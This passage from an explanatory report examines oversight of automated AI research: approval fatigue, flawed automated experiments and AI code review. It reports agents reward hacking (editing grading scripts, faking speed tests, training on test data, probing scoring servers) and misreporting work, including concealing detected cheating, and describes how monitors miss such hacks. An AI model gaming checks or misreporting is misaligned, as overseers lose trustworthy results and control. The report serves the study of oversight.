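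The best reason for such a rule is that building a more capable successor affects every later decision. If people approve a bad experiment, they can reject the next one, but if they allow a dangerous successor, they may have to correct the mistake while opposed by a system that is better than they are at the relevant work. A shared rule would also ease the pressure that Amdahl's law describes, because no company would fall behind its competitors by obeying it. For this reason, IDAIS proposed the red lines as a form of international coordination, with registration of large training runs and market access only for countries that meet the standard. It put the burden on developers to show that their systems will not cross the lines.

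The rule is hard to apply because companies define self-improvement differently. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) explains that some count any contribution by AI to model development, while others mean a process with no people in it. Under the broad definition, an agent that fixes a training script is already improving its successor, so people would have to approve thousands of small changes, which again leads to approval fatigue. Under the narrow one, a single signature before a training run might be enough. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without comprehension is meaningless. If so, the rule requires people to understand what they approve, and a few demanding reviews would satisfy it better than thousands of quick approvals. The word "assistance" also implies that people must do more than sign.

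The leading companies prefer people to set the direction while AI does the work. OpenAI says it wants an automated researcher that works under human supervision. Anthropic describes a similar division of labour, in which people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. The attraction is that people can spend their attention where it is most valuable. In Anthropic's standard test of making training code run faster, Mythos Preview achieved a speed-up of about 52 times, whereas a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic also estimated that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs that its engineers had missed and that caused past incidents on its website.

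Anthropic's results suggest that handing models every decision about what to do next would lose some good human judgment. Mythos Preview usually beat the human choice in the research detours, but in a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic picked both sets according to how well the person had done, so neither shows how often the models' suggestions would be better overall.

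The boundary in this division of labour keeps moving. Fortune (2026) reports that the automated researcher OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028 could set its own research questions. Anthropic thinks research judgment may be another skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires. If so, a company would have to leave research direction to people for the sake of control, not because they are better at it. Keeping people in that role would slow research, as Amdahl's law predicts.

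Other researchers want to automate the whole process, including the review. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, which produced the workshop paper that passed peer review. The system sends its papers to an automated reviewer, which combines five separate AI reviews into one decision. The argument for this design is that human review is slow and inconsistent, whereas an automated reviewer can read everything, does not get tired, and can be compared with thousands of past human decisions. On conference papers from 2025, the automated reviewer's balanced accuracy was 66%. This is the average of the share of accepted papers it accepted and the share of rejected papers it rejected. Human reviewers scored the same in an earlier study of how consistently they judge papers.

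The automated and human reviewers scored equally but tended to make opposite errors. The automated reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected. The human reviewers in the comparison study wrongly accepted only 17%, but they rejected far more papers that deserved acceptance. When review decides what goes into the next model, accepting bad work usually does more harm than rejecting good work, so a lab should not treat the two kinds of reviewer as interchangeable. A stricter threshold would reduce the automated reviewer's wrong acceptances but make it reject more good work.

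People also did more in this experiment than the phrase "end-to-end" suggests. They selected the most promising outputs at each stage and chose three papers to submit, partly by checking that the code implemented the idea correctly. One of the three scored high enough for the workshop, and the team judged none good enough for the main conference. Lu and colleagues used models from 2025 and found that newer models produced better papers, so these results probably understate what such a system could do now.

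Recursive, a startup founded by former research leaders from several large AI companies, has gone further towards a closed loop. Its chief executive, Richard Socher, told Thought Economics that its AI will improve itself with "much, much less human intervention" than at any other lab. According to Amazon (2026), which will supply its computing power, the startup's system set records on three benchmarks, including one on which people had been trying to improve results for two years. Some of the gains were small. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports that on one benchmark the system cut the time to train a small model from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.

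Recursive chose problems with clear metrics, little random variation, and scoring programs that it could harden against cheating. BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results* reports attempts to cheat on all three benchmarks. Some submissions stored earlier outputs instead of computing them, or exploited the way the benchmark measured time. Recursive responded with increasingly strict automatic checks. This is good evidence that a loop can work where everyone agrees on the score and the developer keeps improving the checks. Choosing what data a model should learn from is harder to score, and a mistake may not show up for months.

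In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI before joining OpenAI, says the real gap is verification. If an AI cannot tell whether its own result is good, the self-improvement loop may stall after one round. Jeff Clune, a co-founder of Recursive and co-author of the AI Scientist paper, told Schlak that solutions exist for all the obstacles and only need refinement, but he put the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five.

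Mitchell and colleagues question whether the person in the loop can oversee the agent effectively, which the other views mostly take for granted. With current agents, one person must pursue a goal and monitor the agent at the same time, while the agent produces text faster than that person can read it. Long use may also erode the skills needed to notice mistakes. If companies train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that tired people accept. Under these conditions, more requests for approval could make oversight worse.

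Decades of research on automation have documented that people become inattentive when they monitor machines that rarely fail. Much of the evidence about AI comes from essay writing, chatbots and developers' accounts of their own work, so its relevance to research labs is less certain. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. They also argue that better logs and explanations won't solve the problem, because a log doesn't help someone who has stopped reading. They recommend that companies keep human oversight but ask for approval less often, group related actions so that a reviewer can judge them together,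 and give the review to someone who does not benefit from approving the actions. The permission list above follows much of this advice.

### The dispute over the companies' plans

In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) says she thinks the companies are planning for people to lose control. She describes a research chief who reads an AI-written report on the next generation of models and receives another before finishing the first. In her account, hundreds of thousands of agents do the research, and people try to work out what happened. She argues that people do not have enough attention to monitor that many agents, so they would have to rely on AI to tell them what AI is doing. She also believes that the public would try to stop the plan if it understood it. She calls it the plan for "next spring", earlier than the March 2028 date OpenAI has given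 for its automated researcher.

Based on their publications, the companies would probably reply that people will do less of the research but will still supervise it. Anthropic expects that, even with full recursive self-improvement, people would move most of their effort to oversight and verification, using new tools to check AI's work. The companies could add that automated reviewers already catch bugs that people miss. Anthropic has also said that more time would probably be good, but that stopping alone would accomplish much less.

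This reply answers the charge that the companies want to give up control, but it does not solve the shortage of attention, which Anthropic's own account of code review confirms on a smaller scale. More AI reviewers would help only if their mistakes differ from those of the agents they check, and if people can find out when the reviewers fail. Piper does not show that every agent needs a human monitor. People could keep control of a very large research programme by requiring human approval at a few well-chosen points, provided that the people approving had the time and knowledge to refuse. The companies could make their reply more convincing by stating which decisions will still need a person's approval in 2028 and how long that person will have to make each one.

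## Checking automated experiments for hidden errors

An approver with enough time and the power to refuse still has to know whether a result is true. An agent can produce working code, a clear chart and a fluent summary for an experiment that did not test what it was supposed to. These signs of careful work used to take a person some effort, but an agent can produce them with almost none, so the approver can no longer infer much from them.

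### Four failures in automated papers

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for four failure modes in two open-source systems that carry out research from idea to finished paper: Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, a version of the system whose paper passed workshop review. They invented a task that could not have appeared in either system's training. Each example is a row of coloured shapes that a hidden rule accepts or rejects, and the research system has to find a method that learns the rule.

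Inappropriate benchmark selection means testing a method on data that make it look good. Researchers gave each system a list of 20 randomly named datasets, spread across five difficulty levels, and asked it to pick four. When the list included the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of The AI Scientist's picks came from the easiest level, compared with 18% when the scores were left out. Agent Laboratory picked the first four datasets on the list in 82% of runs, however the list was ordered.

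Data leakage occurs when information from the test set gets into training, so the test no longer measures how well a method works on new data. To detect it, the team randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that had learned the true rule would then score about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would be suspicious. Neither system leaked test labels into training, but The AI Scientist reported 97% or more in four of its 20 runs. The team traced such scores to its tendency to replace the supplied data with a smaller or synthetic set. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs, and neither paper disclosed it.

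Metric misuse is reporting whichever measure makes the results look best. The team supplied two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one based on shape and one on colour, and corrupted the test labels so that scores would be worse on one than on the other. It found no sign that the systems chose the better-scoring measure on purpose, but their choices were arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape-based measure in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, and usually reported both when the colour-based measure came first. The AI Scientist often substituted measures of its own.

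Post-hoc selection bias comes from trying many things and reporting the one with the best test score. Researchers are supposed to use validation data to choose between versions and save the test data for the end. The team took sets of five finished experiments that ranked the same way on training, validation and test data, then reversed only the test scores. This should not have affected the choice, but The AI Scientist went from never choosing the experiment with the worst training and validation scores to choosing it 49% of the time. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%.

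Both systems ran on models that are now well out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. The selection bias may last longer than the other problems because the component that picks the winner can see the test scores, and a better model in the same design could still use them to choose.

### The best of twenty useless changes

Selection can mislead even when nobody does anything improper. Suppose an agent tries 20 changes to a training recipe and none of them has any effect. Random variation still moves each measured gain up or down, with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of the 20 will look about 1.9 points better than the original recipe. If the agent runs a 5% significance test on each change (a test that a useless change passes one time in 20), the chance that at least one passes is

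1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

The same noise can easily hide a real improvement. If one of the 20 changes truly adds one point, it will rank first only about 23% of the time. Running every change four times and averaging the results halves the noise and raises that figure to about 56%.

A standard correction divides the 5% by the number of attempts. Each change must then pass at 0.25%, which here requires a gain of about 2.8 points. This works only if the approver knows the number of attempts, and abandoned ones may be recorded only in the agent's log. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. In the filter project, all versions of the filter would share an error because they would be compared with the same unfiltered run, which restarted with the wrong setting. Each version would look about three points too good.

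People make the same mistake, but agents can try many more changes. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 agent runs in a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agents cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2%. In the example above, the best of 10,000 useless changes would look about 3.9 points better. The record may well be real, since the agents built on earlier results rather than drawing changes at random, but such a small gain from so many runs needs to be confirmed with fresh runs before anyone relies on it. METR (2026) says that reports of such contributions are biased towards successes, which makes it hard to generalise from them.

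### Reward hacking in research tasks

An agent can also get a false result by gaming the score. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Meta, collected examples from machine-learning research tasks. One agent edited the grading script to keep its best run instead of the average. Another, asked to make a language model respond faster, returned dummy text during the speed test, which raised the measured speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens (pieces of text) a second. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents ten hours to train a model on their own. Some trained on the test set, and others submitted a finished model they had downloaded.

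How often this happens depends heavily on the task. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted an optional shortcut in each of three prediction tasks. In one task, the same people or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test data, so an agent could look up a person's usual value instead of learning to predict it. Doing so raised the public score but failed on a hidden test with new people. Across seven agents, AI judges classed the final solution as reward hacking in 57% of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76%.

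When Prasad and colleagues repeated the runs with an explicit warning against leakage and similar shortcuts, the rate fell by only 6.2 points, to 54%. They added the warning because the basic instructions asked for a high public score and did not mention validity, so the agents may have been doing only what they were told. Most agents showed in their logs that they had recognised the problem.

By contrast, Li and colleagues found that their agents rarely hacked when the instructions prohibited it, so they had to insert most of the hacks in their dataset artificially. The choice of model may be part of the reason. They used GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and in BAITBENCH the warning worked best on GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24 points. The type of cheating probably matters too, because faking a results file plainly breaks the rules, while using a pattern in the data looks a lot like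 ordinary modelling. Writing "do not cheat" in the instructions should therefore protect a lab less against shortcuts in the data than against fabrication.

Some evidence suggests that reward hacking need not get worse as AI systems improve themselves. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) follows a line of agents that rewrote their own harness, the software around the model, and kept the versions with the best grades. On 38 test cases of a kind not used in the selection, the original agent reward-hacked in 55%, a later version in 39% and an even later one in 32%. An agent with a harness designed by people did so in 39%. The sample is small and nobody knows which rewrites caused the fall, but selecting for grades did not make these agents cheat more often on the new kind of test.

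### Agents that overstate their work

An agent's report may be misleading even when its score is legitimate. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by Greenblatt, describes agents that left tasks unfinished and reported them as complete. When he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published paper and test some variations, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so in its report. When asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted immediately that it had not.

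In another case, Greenblatt had several agents work on the same problem and asked a model to merge their approaches. One approach scored better because of blatant cheating. The merging model had detected this, and confirmed it when asked, but had not clearly reported it. As a result, Greenblatt wasted time improving a fake result. AI reviewers helped, although the agents' write-ups sometimes led them to overrate the work. The reviewers also missed more cheating when nobody had told them what kind to look for.

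These are one user's observations, mostly of two models, on tasks near the limit of what those models could do. Greenblatt acknowledged that typical software work would show fewer problems. He gave about a 70% chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, but he expected similar problems to persist in work that even experts find hard to check.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites similar results from developers for somewhat newer models on coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, but researchers often can't tell in advance whether an idea can work, and an agent that cannot report failure is least reliable when the idea fails.

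Bowkis and colleagues at AISI also explain why errors in automated research may be harder to spot than errors in human research. Training agents on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person would not think to check for. For example, an agent testing whether a model is scheming might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so tip off the model.

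### Weak models supervising strong ones

Most of these problems occurred in Anthropic's April 2026 study of weak models supervising strong ones. The weak model represents people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The teacher was a model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The teacher labelled pairs of chatbot answers according to which one people would prefer, and made many mistakes. The student then had to learn from those labels. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

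(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score if trained on correct labels − teacher's score).

A result of 0 means that the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the teacher's mistakes did no harm.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, sharing findings and code, and reached 0.97. The effort cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they could invent new methods while the researchers tuned existing ones, and because two people work far fewer than 800 hours in a week.

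People chose the problem, the scoring rules, the models and the data. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that examine a model's internals or changing the weight of each training example. Without those hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human result, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). People also had to find and disqualify results that came from cheating, so Anthropic understated their role when it later wrote that their only meaningful contribution was setting the direction.

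The agents cheated in several ways. The team had removed all the correct labels from their working environment, but the agents could still send predictions to a scoring server. Some changed one prediction at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Others trained with many random seeds (the numbers that set the random choices in a run) and kept the run that happened to score best. In a maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and the agents found new ones after the team patched the environment.

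Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited access to the scoring server effectively turned their test set into a validation set, so selection probably inflated the score of 0.97. They therefore tried the two best methods on new kinds of data, allowing some retuning. The top method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human baseline. The runner-up scored 0.75 on maths but made the coding results worse. This is good evidence that the agents had found a real improvement, but that how much it helped depended on the data.

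The team then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The half-point improvement was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the 0.97 method may never have been tested on that system. They suspect that they did not draw a strong enough signal from the larger model, and they tried only one simple way of doing so. The failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that the ideas do not work at scale, though nobody has shown that they do.

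### Checking a result, step by step

The protection that takes the least effort is to record the plan before the experiment starts. In the filter project, the researcher would write down the question, the set of programming problems, the measure, the number of runs and the smallest gain that would justify using the filter, and store the note where the agent cannot change it. This prevents an agent from choosing an easy benchmark or a flattering measure after seeing the results. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a follow-up to the weak-to-strong study that used a version of this protection. The agents looked for ways to reduce ten faults in AI models, such as deception, and had to write a short paper about each method before seeing any result. A monitor then compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they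 differed.

Such rules need not prevent exploration. In the April study, agents did worse when people prescribed every step of their work. A lab can let agents explore freely and apply the written plan only to the final test.

The next step is to keep the test data out of reach. Hiding the answers is not enough, because an agent learns something about the test from every score it receives. In the weak-to-strong study, limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours. Chen and colleagues kept a separate benchmark that the agents did not know about, and used the operating system to block access to it. They then used this benchmark to decide which method to test further, so it was no longer a clean test of that method. For that, they relied on a simulated audit that had played no part in the choice.

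Finding hidden errors can require reading the full logs. Luo and colleagues measured how much the logs help by giving an AI auditor 200 projects for each failure mode, half of them flawed. When the auditor had only the finished paper, it did about as well as random guessing.

| Failure mode | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% |
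| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection bias | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With the logs and code, the auditor caught 78% of the flawed projects, up from 47%, but it also flagged 30% of the sound ones. If a lab ran 1,000 projects and 100 were flawed, the auditor would flag 78 of those and 270 sound ones, so fewer than one in four flagged projects would be flawed. The team inserted some of the flaws by hand and altered the logs to match, and an agent that concealed what it had done would be harder to catch. A newer auditor would probably do better. Even so, the experiment shows that a reviewer who sees only the write-up has very little evidence for judging whether a project is sound.

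Reading everything by hand is rarely practical. Li and colleagues assembled 169 logs that each contained reward hacking. The median log had over a million characters and 264 commands, of which one was a hack. They asked AI monitors to identify the exact commands that were hacks. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of them on average, and 70% of the commands it flagged were hacks. Because every log contained a hack, the test did not measure false alarms on honest work. Greenblatt found that a lab can improve its chances of catching errors by asking narrow questions. In the filter project, asking "Did any run restart, and did its settings change?" would probably have revealed the fault, while "Please review this experiment" might not have.

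An independent rerun can expose errors that nobody thought to look for. Repeating the same script with new random seeds shows whether a gain was luck, but it also repeats any mistake in the script, so a second person or agent should rebuild the experiment from the written plan. In the filter project, the rebuilt comparison would use the right setting, and the three-point gain would shrink or disappear. The rebuild should preferably use a different model, because Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents with shared training may share mistakes. For the twelve-person lab with 200 chips, three 100-chip-hour runs of each of the two small models would take 600 chip-hours, less than 2% of one week's supply. That much compute is justified for any result that will shape a large run, but not for every idea an agent tries.

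The last step is to repeat the test at a larger scale, because an effect in a small model may not appear in a large one. If the filter adds three points to the smallest model, two to a model four times as large and one to a model sixteen times as large, it will probably add nothing to the model the company wants to build. Chen and colleagues found that their agents' methods still worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, though even the largest had only 14 billion parameters. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a simulated safety audit, close to the released model's 72%. That is more encouraging than the half-point gain in April, but the agent had optimised against the same audit used to measure its success.

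With most of these safeguards in place, Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. The true rate could be higher, because another Claude model did the monitoring, and the best monitor in Li and colleagues' test missed more than a quarter of hacking commands. None of the known cheats became a headline result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the reported scores are still somewhat inflated, because each comes from the best of roughly 150 methods.

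### Research without a clear score

Checking an experiment is easiest when it produces a number that people agree on. Another version of the follow-up paper, more modestly titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Judging whether a new model is safe to deploy is research of that kind, because someone has to decide how well each test predicts behavior in real use and how to combine the results of dozens of tests into one conclusion.

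Bowkis and colleagues argue that an overall conclusion drawn from many experiments can be wrong even if every experiment is sound. Suppose that ten experiments all suggest a model is safe, and that each had a 10% chance of giving that result for an unsafe model. The chance that an unsafe model would pass all ten is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but 10% if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption. Agents that share a model and its training data are more likely to share assumptions, and they can run so many experiments that nobody notices what the experiments have in common.

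Science has usually recovered from this sort of mistake because later experiments contradicted the earlier ones. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but point out that with a dangerous AI system, the contradicting evidence might appear only after deployment. Their argument applies less to the filter project. If its reported gain is false, the next large model will write slightly worse code than the company expected, and somebody will eventually look for the cause.

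## Reviewing code that AI writes faster than people can read

If the filter project succeeds, its code joins the developer's shared codebase, where other people and agents will build on it. Most software teams first require a code review, in which a colleague reads the changed lines in the pull request, asks questions, and either approves the change or sends it back. Automated tests can show that the code works in the cases someone thought to test, but a reviewer can ask whether those were the right cases and whether the project needs the change at all. Review also spreads knowledge of the code beyond its author, and when the author is an agent, the reviewer may be the only person who has read it.

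A common guideline is to review no more than 200 lines of code an hour. Suppose each engineer on a team reviews one colleague's work at that rate. If the colleague submits 100 lines a day, the review takes half an hour. If agents raise that to 800 lines, the same eightfold rise Anthropic reported, it takes four hours. At 1,600 lines it takes the whole working day, so the engineer has to read faster or leave some code unread.

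In an older study, how people reviewed code predicted bugs more consistently than how much of it they reviewed. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) compared review records from three open-source projects with the bugs that developers fixed in the six months after each release. The share of changes that anyone had reviewed helped to predict bugs in only two of four releases. In all three releases with enough data, parts of the software where more changes went through without discussion had more bugs, even after the study controlled for factors such as earlier bugs. Approval at more than 200 lines an hour predicted bugs in one release. In another, the parts where at least 84% of changes were approved only by their own author had an estimated five extra bugs.

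The study's estimates are rounded up, and neglected code may have more bugs for other reasons, so five is not a reliable measure of the effect of skipping review. The results are still a good reason not to treat every approval as a review.

### Fewer comments on more code

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs that AI has strained reviewers, using 2,135 open-source repositories (collections of project code) from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents left detectable traces such as signatures on their work, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. By the last quarter of that period, about 17% of pull requests carried such a trace. The true share is higher, because many tools leave none. The median regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code as in early 2024.

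| Type of change | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Human comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Human comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI detected | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| AI detected | none found | 71% | none found | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Over the nine months, people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when projects with more core contributors are given more weight, so it may have more to do with which projects use AI than with how reviewers treat AI's code.

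The 42 high-volume accounts each merged at least 300 pull requests in one of the quarters studied. Their share of all merged changes rose from under 5% to about 15%. In projects that were active throughout, the review rate for these accounts fell less, to a quarterly median of about 40%. Bodkin and colleagues defined the group by volume and did not check how much of its work came from AI.

Comments per thousand lines fell by about half, even where nobody detected AI. Much of the fall comes from the larger size of the changes, so it doesn't show that reviewers were paying half as much attention. By the study's counts, the average reviewed change without detected AI grew by about 65%, from about 370 lines to 600, while the number of comments on it fell by about a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.10.

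Comments are also only a proxy for attention, since a reviewer can read closely and have nothing to add, or leave a trivial remark after a glance. Cleaner code needs fewer comments, an AI reviewer may already have raised the obvious points, and the line counts include automatically generated files. The steady review rate of almost 80% doesn't prove that people still understand the code either, because an approval after ten seconds counts as a review.

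Open-source projects may also differ from AI companies, which publish no comparable figures. The evidence from inside the companies is anecdotal. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and a colleague of his who recalls that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

### Ways of reading less

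One remedy is to make each change smaller. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), which compares pull requests from agents and people, recommends giving agents narrow tasks because projects accept fewer of the agents' larger changes. A reviewer can hold 100 lines in mind more easily than 800. However, splitting 800 lines into eight pull requests still leaves 800 lines to read, and a fault that depends on how the pieces fit together may not be visible in any one of them. Smaller changes save time only if the narrower task also leads the agent to write less code.

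Reviewing code according to its risk does reduce the reading. In the twelve-person lab, people could read every line that affects the training data, the scoring scripts or the agents' permissions, and leave the charts and one-off scripts to automatic checks. If 100 of the 800 daily lines are in the first group, the engineer is back to half an hour of reading a day. But someone has to decide in advance which code is dangerous. The script that restarted the crashed training run would probably have counted as routine maintenance, but its wrong default setting spoiled the comparison.

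Random sampling can reveal mistakes in that decision. Suppose 5% of the changes that nobody reads contain a serious fault that a careful reader would catch. If the lab reads 45 of them at random, the chance of finding at least one fault is

1 − 0.95^45 ≈ 0.90.

If only 1% are faulty, the lab has to read about 230 for the same chance. (Bodkin and colleagues use this calculation to plan their proposed audits of whether staff understand their work.) Sampling shows that a problem exists but removes little of it. If the lab merges 1,000 such changes a month and 50 are faulty, a sample of 45 will catch two or three on average. The lab would then have to work out what the faulty changes have in common and read more changes of that kind. The lab could sensibly read all the high-risk code and a random sample of the rest, chosen after the agents have finished.

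### What summaries leave out

Reviewers can also read the agent's own description of a change, which is usually fluent, instead of the code. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) studied 23,247 pull requests from five agents and found that 1.7% had descriptions badly inconsistent with the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Among the 432 full or partial mismatches classified by hand, 45% claimed changes the agent had not made and 22% understated how much it had changed.

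Understatement is probably the more serious problem for an overseer. If a promised feature is missing, somebody will notice when they try to use it, but nobody looks for an edit that the description never mentioned. Mismatches were also most common in routine chores (4.0%) and code restructuring (3.5%), two kinds of change that a lab that reviews by risk might approve with little scrutiny.

The 1.7% figure is probably too low for those agents. The researchers flagged pull requests with a simple score, based partly on whether the description was long enough and mentioned the right types of file. In a manual check, the score found only 55% of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of the pull requests it flagged were false alarms. It also could not detect a description that named the right files but misstated what the code did. However, projects accepted only 28% of the flagged pull requests,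 compared with 80% of the others, so reviewers may have noticed many of the problems. Newer agents may also describe their work more accurately.

The problem gets harder when one person oversees many agents. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, argues that at that scale software must compress the agents' output before any person sees it. He imagines 10,000 agents that each produce 1,000 tokens a second, or roughly 10^12 tokens a day. A thousand researchers reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would get through about 10^8 words a day. If a token is roughly a word, they could read about one part in 10,000 of the output. Lermen projects that this fraction will fall to about one part in a million over four years if the number of agents grows with the world's computing power.

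Compressing the filter project's 40,000-line log to one part in 10,000 leaves a four-line summary. Those four lines would probably cover the question, the method, the three-point gain and the recommendation. They would almost certainly omit the line recording that a run restarted, because restarts are normal and the summarising model would have no basis for treating this one as important. Every sentence in a summary can therefore be accurate even when the summary omits the one fact that would have changed the decision.

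The ratio somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because much of what agents write is repetition and failed attempts, and no manager reads everything a human team types either. But a manager can usually question the people who did the work, and they may remember an odd event they left out of their report. With agents, the closest equivalent is to go back to the log, which a reader does only if something in the summary looks wrong.

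Fixed rules for summaries can help. A lab could require every summary to list all restarts, changed settings and deleted tests. Ordinary software can extract these because listing them all requires no judgment about which ones matter. The lab could also require each claim to link to the lines of code or log that support it. These rules work only for the kinds of events that someone has already learned to worry about.

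For everything else, an AI system has to decide what to pass on. Lermen cites Google DeepMind's proposal for a hierarchy in which monitors that use little compute send uncertain cases to more capable ones. He objects that this requires an AI overseer that people can trust, which safety researchers are still trying to produce.

### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can read every line of code, so it doesn't have to summarize the code before looking for faults. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can be merged. Anthropic estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past website incidents. This is encouraging even though the reviews would have missed the rest, because skilled engineers had already missed all of these bugs.

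The estimate does not show how well Claude reviews its own work. Anthropic presents the bugs as mistakes by its engineers, and a reviewer that is good at catching human mistakes may be worse at catching its own. The estimate also does not include how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test. (A "lights-off" factory is one where AI writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision.) The test collected bugs that people had found in real projects and asked AI reviewers to examine the changes that introduced them. The reviewers were not told that a bug was present, and succeeded if one of their top five comments identified it. On 1,000 open-source changes, the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier,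 caught 47.7%.

Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had spotted before a change was merged, but only 64.2% of those that people found afterwards. On 800 changes from a large company's private code, scores were up to 25.5 points lower, partly because more of the bugs could not be recognised without knowing the rest of the project. An AI company's code is also private, so the lower scores are probably the better guide to what AI reviewers would catch there. The AI reviewers also did worse on large changes, where human reviewers most want help, and sometimes relied on a misleading description or code comment. They ran the code in fewer than one in ten of their steps.

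Yang and colleagues measured how many known bugs the reviewers caught, but not how often they criticised correct code. Encouraging the reviewers to explore the project more raised their catch rate by up to 5.8% and cost about 10% more. But *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate prompts can make models criticise correct code more often. If a lab tunes its reviewer only to catch more bugs, the reviewer could criticise so much correct code that engineers ignore it.

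Developers already seem selective about AI's advice. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), projects adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. Some of that difference may be distrust, but the AI suggestions that projects adopted also increased the code's length and complexity more than people's did. Over 95% of the AI comments were about defects or code improvements. People also asked questions to understand the change, discussed testing and shared knowledge, so replacing human reviewers would lose some benefits of review even if AI caught every bug.

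AI reviewers seem weakest when no test or specification settles the answer. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) looked at the instruction files that tell coding agents how to behave in a project. In 109 of the 139 cases where people and AI had both reviewed an AI-written file, the people raised a concern that the AI had missed. The AI reviewers commented much more on formatting, while the people commented much more on what was missing. In a separate test, three AI reviewers with access to the whole project reproduced between 1.3% and 3.9% of 1,912 concerns that people had raised.

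The scoring was strict, and an AI reviewer that raises different concerns from a human reviewer is not necessarily wrong. But a permission list for research agents is very similar to these files, so a lab that lets AI review changes to its list would probably get a well-formatted list, with little assurance that it contained the right rules.

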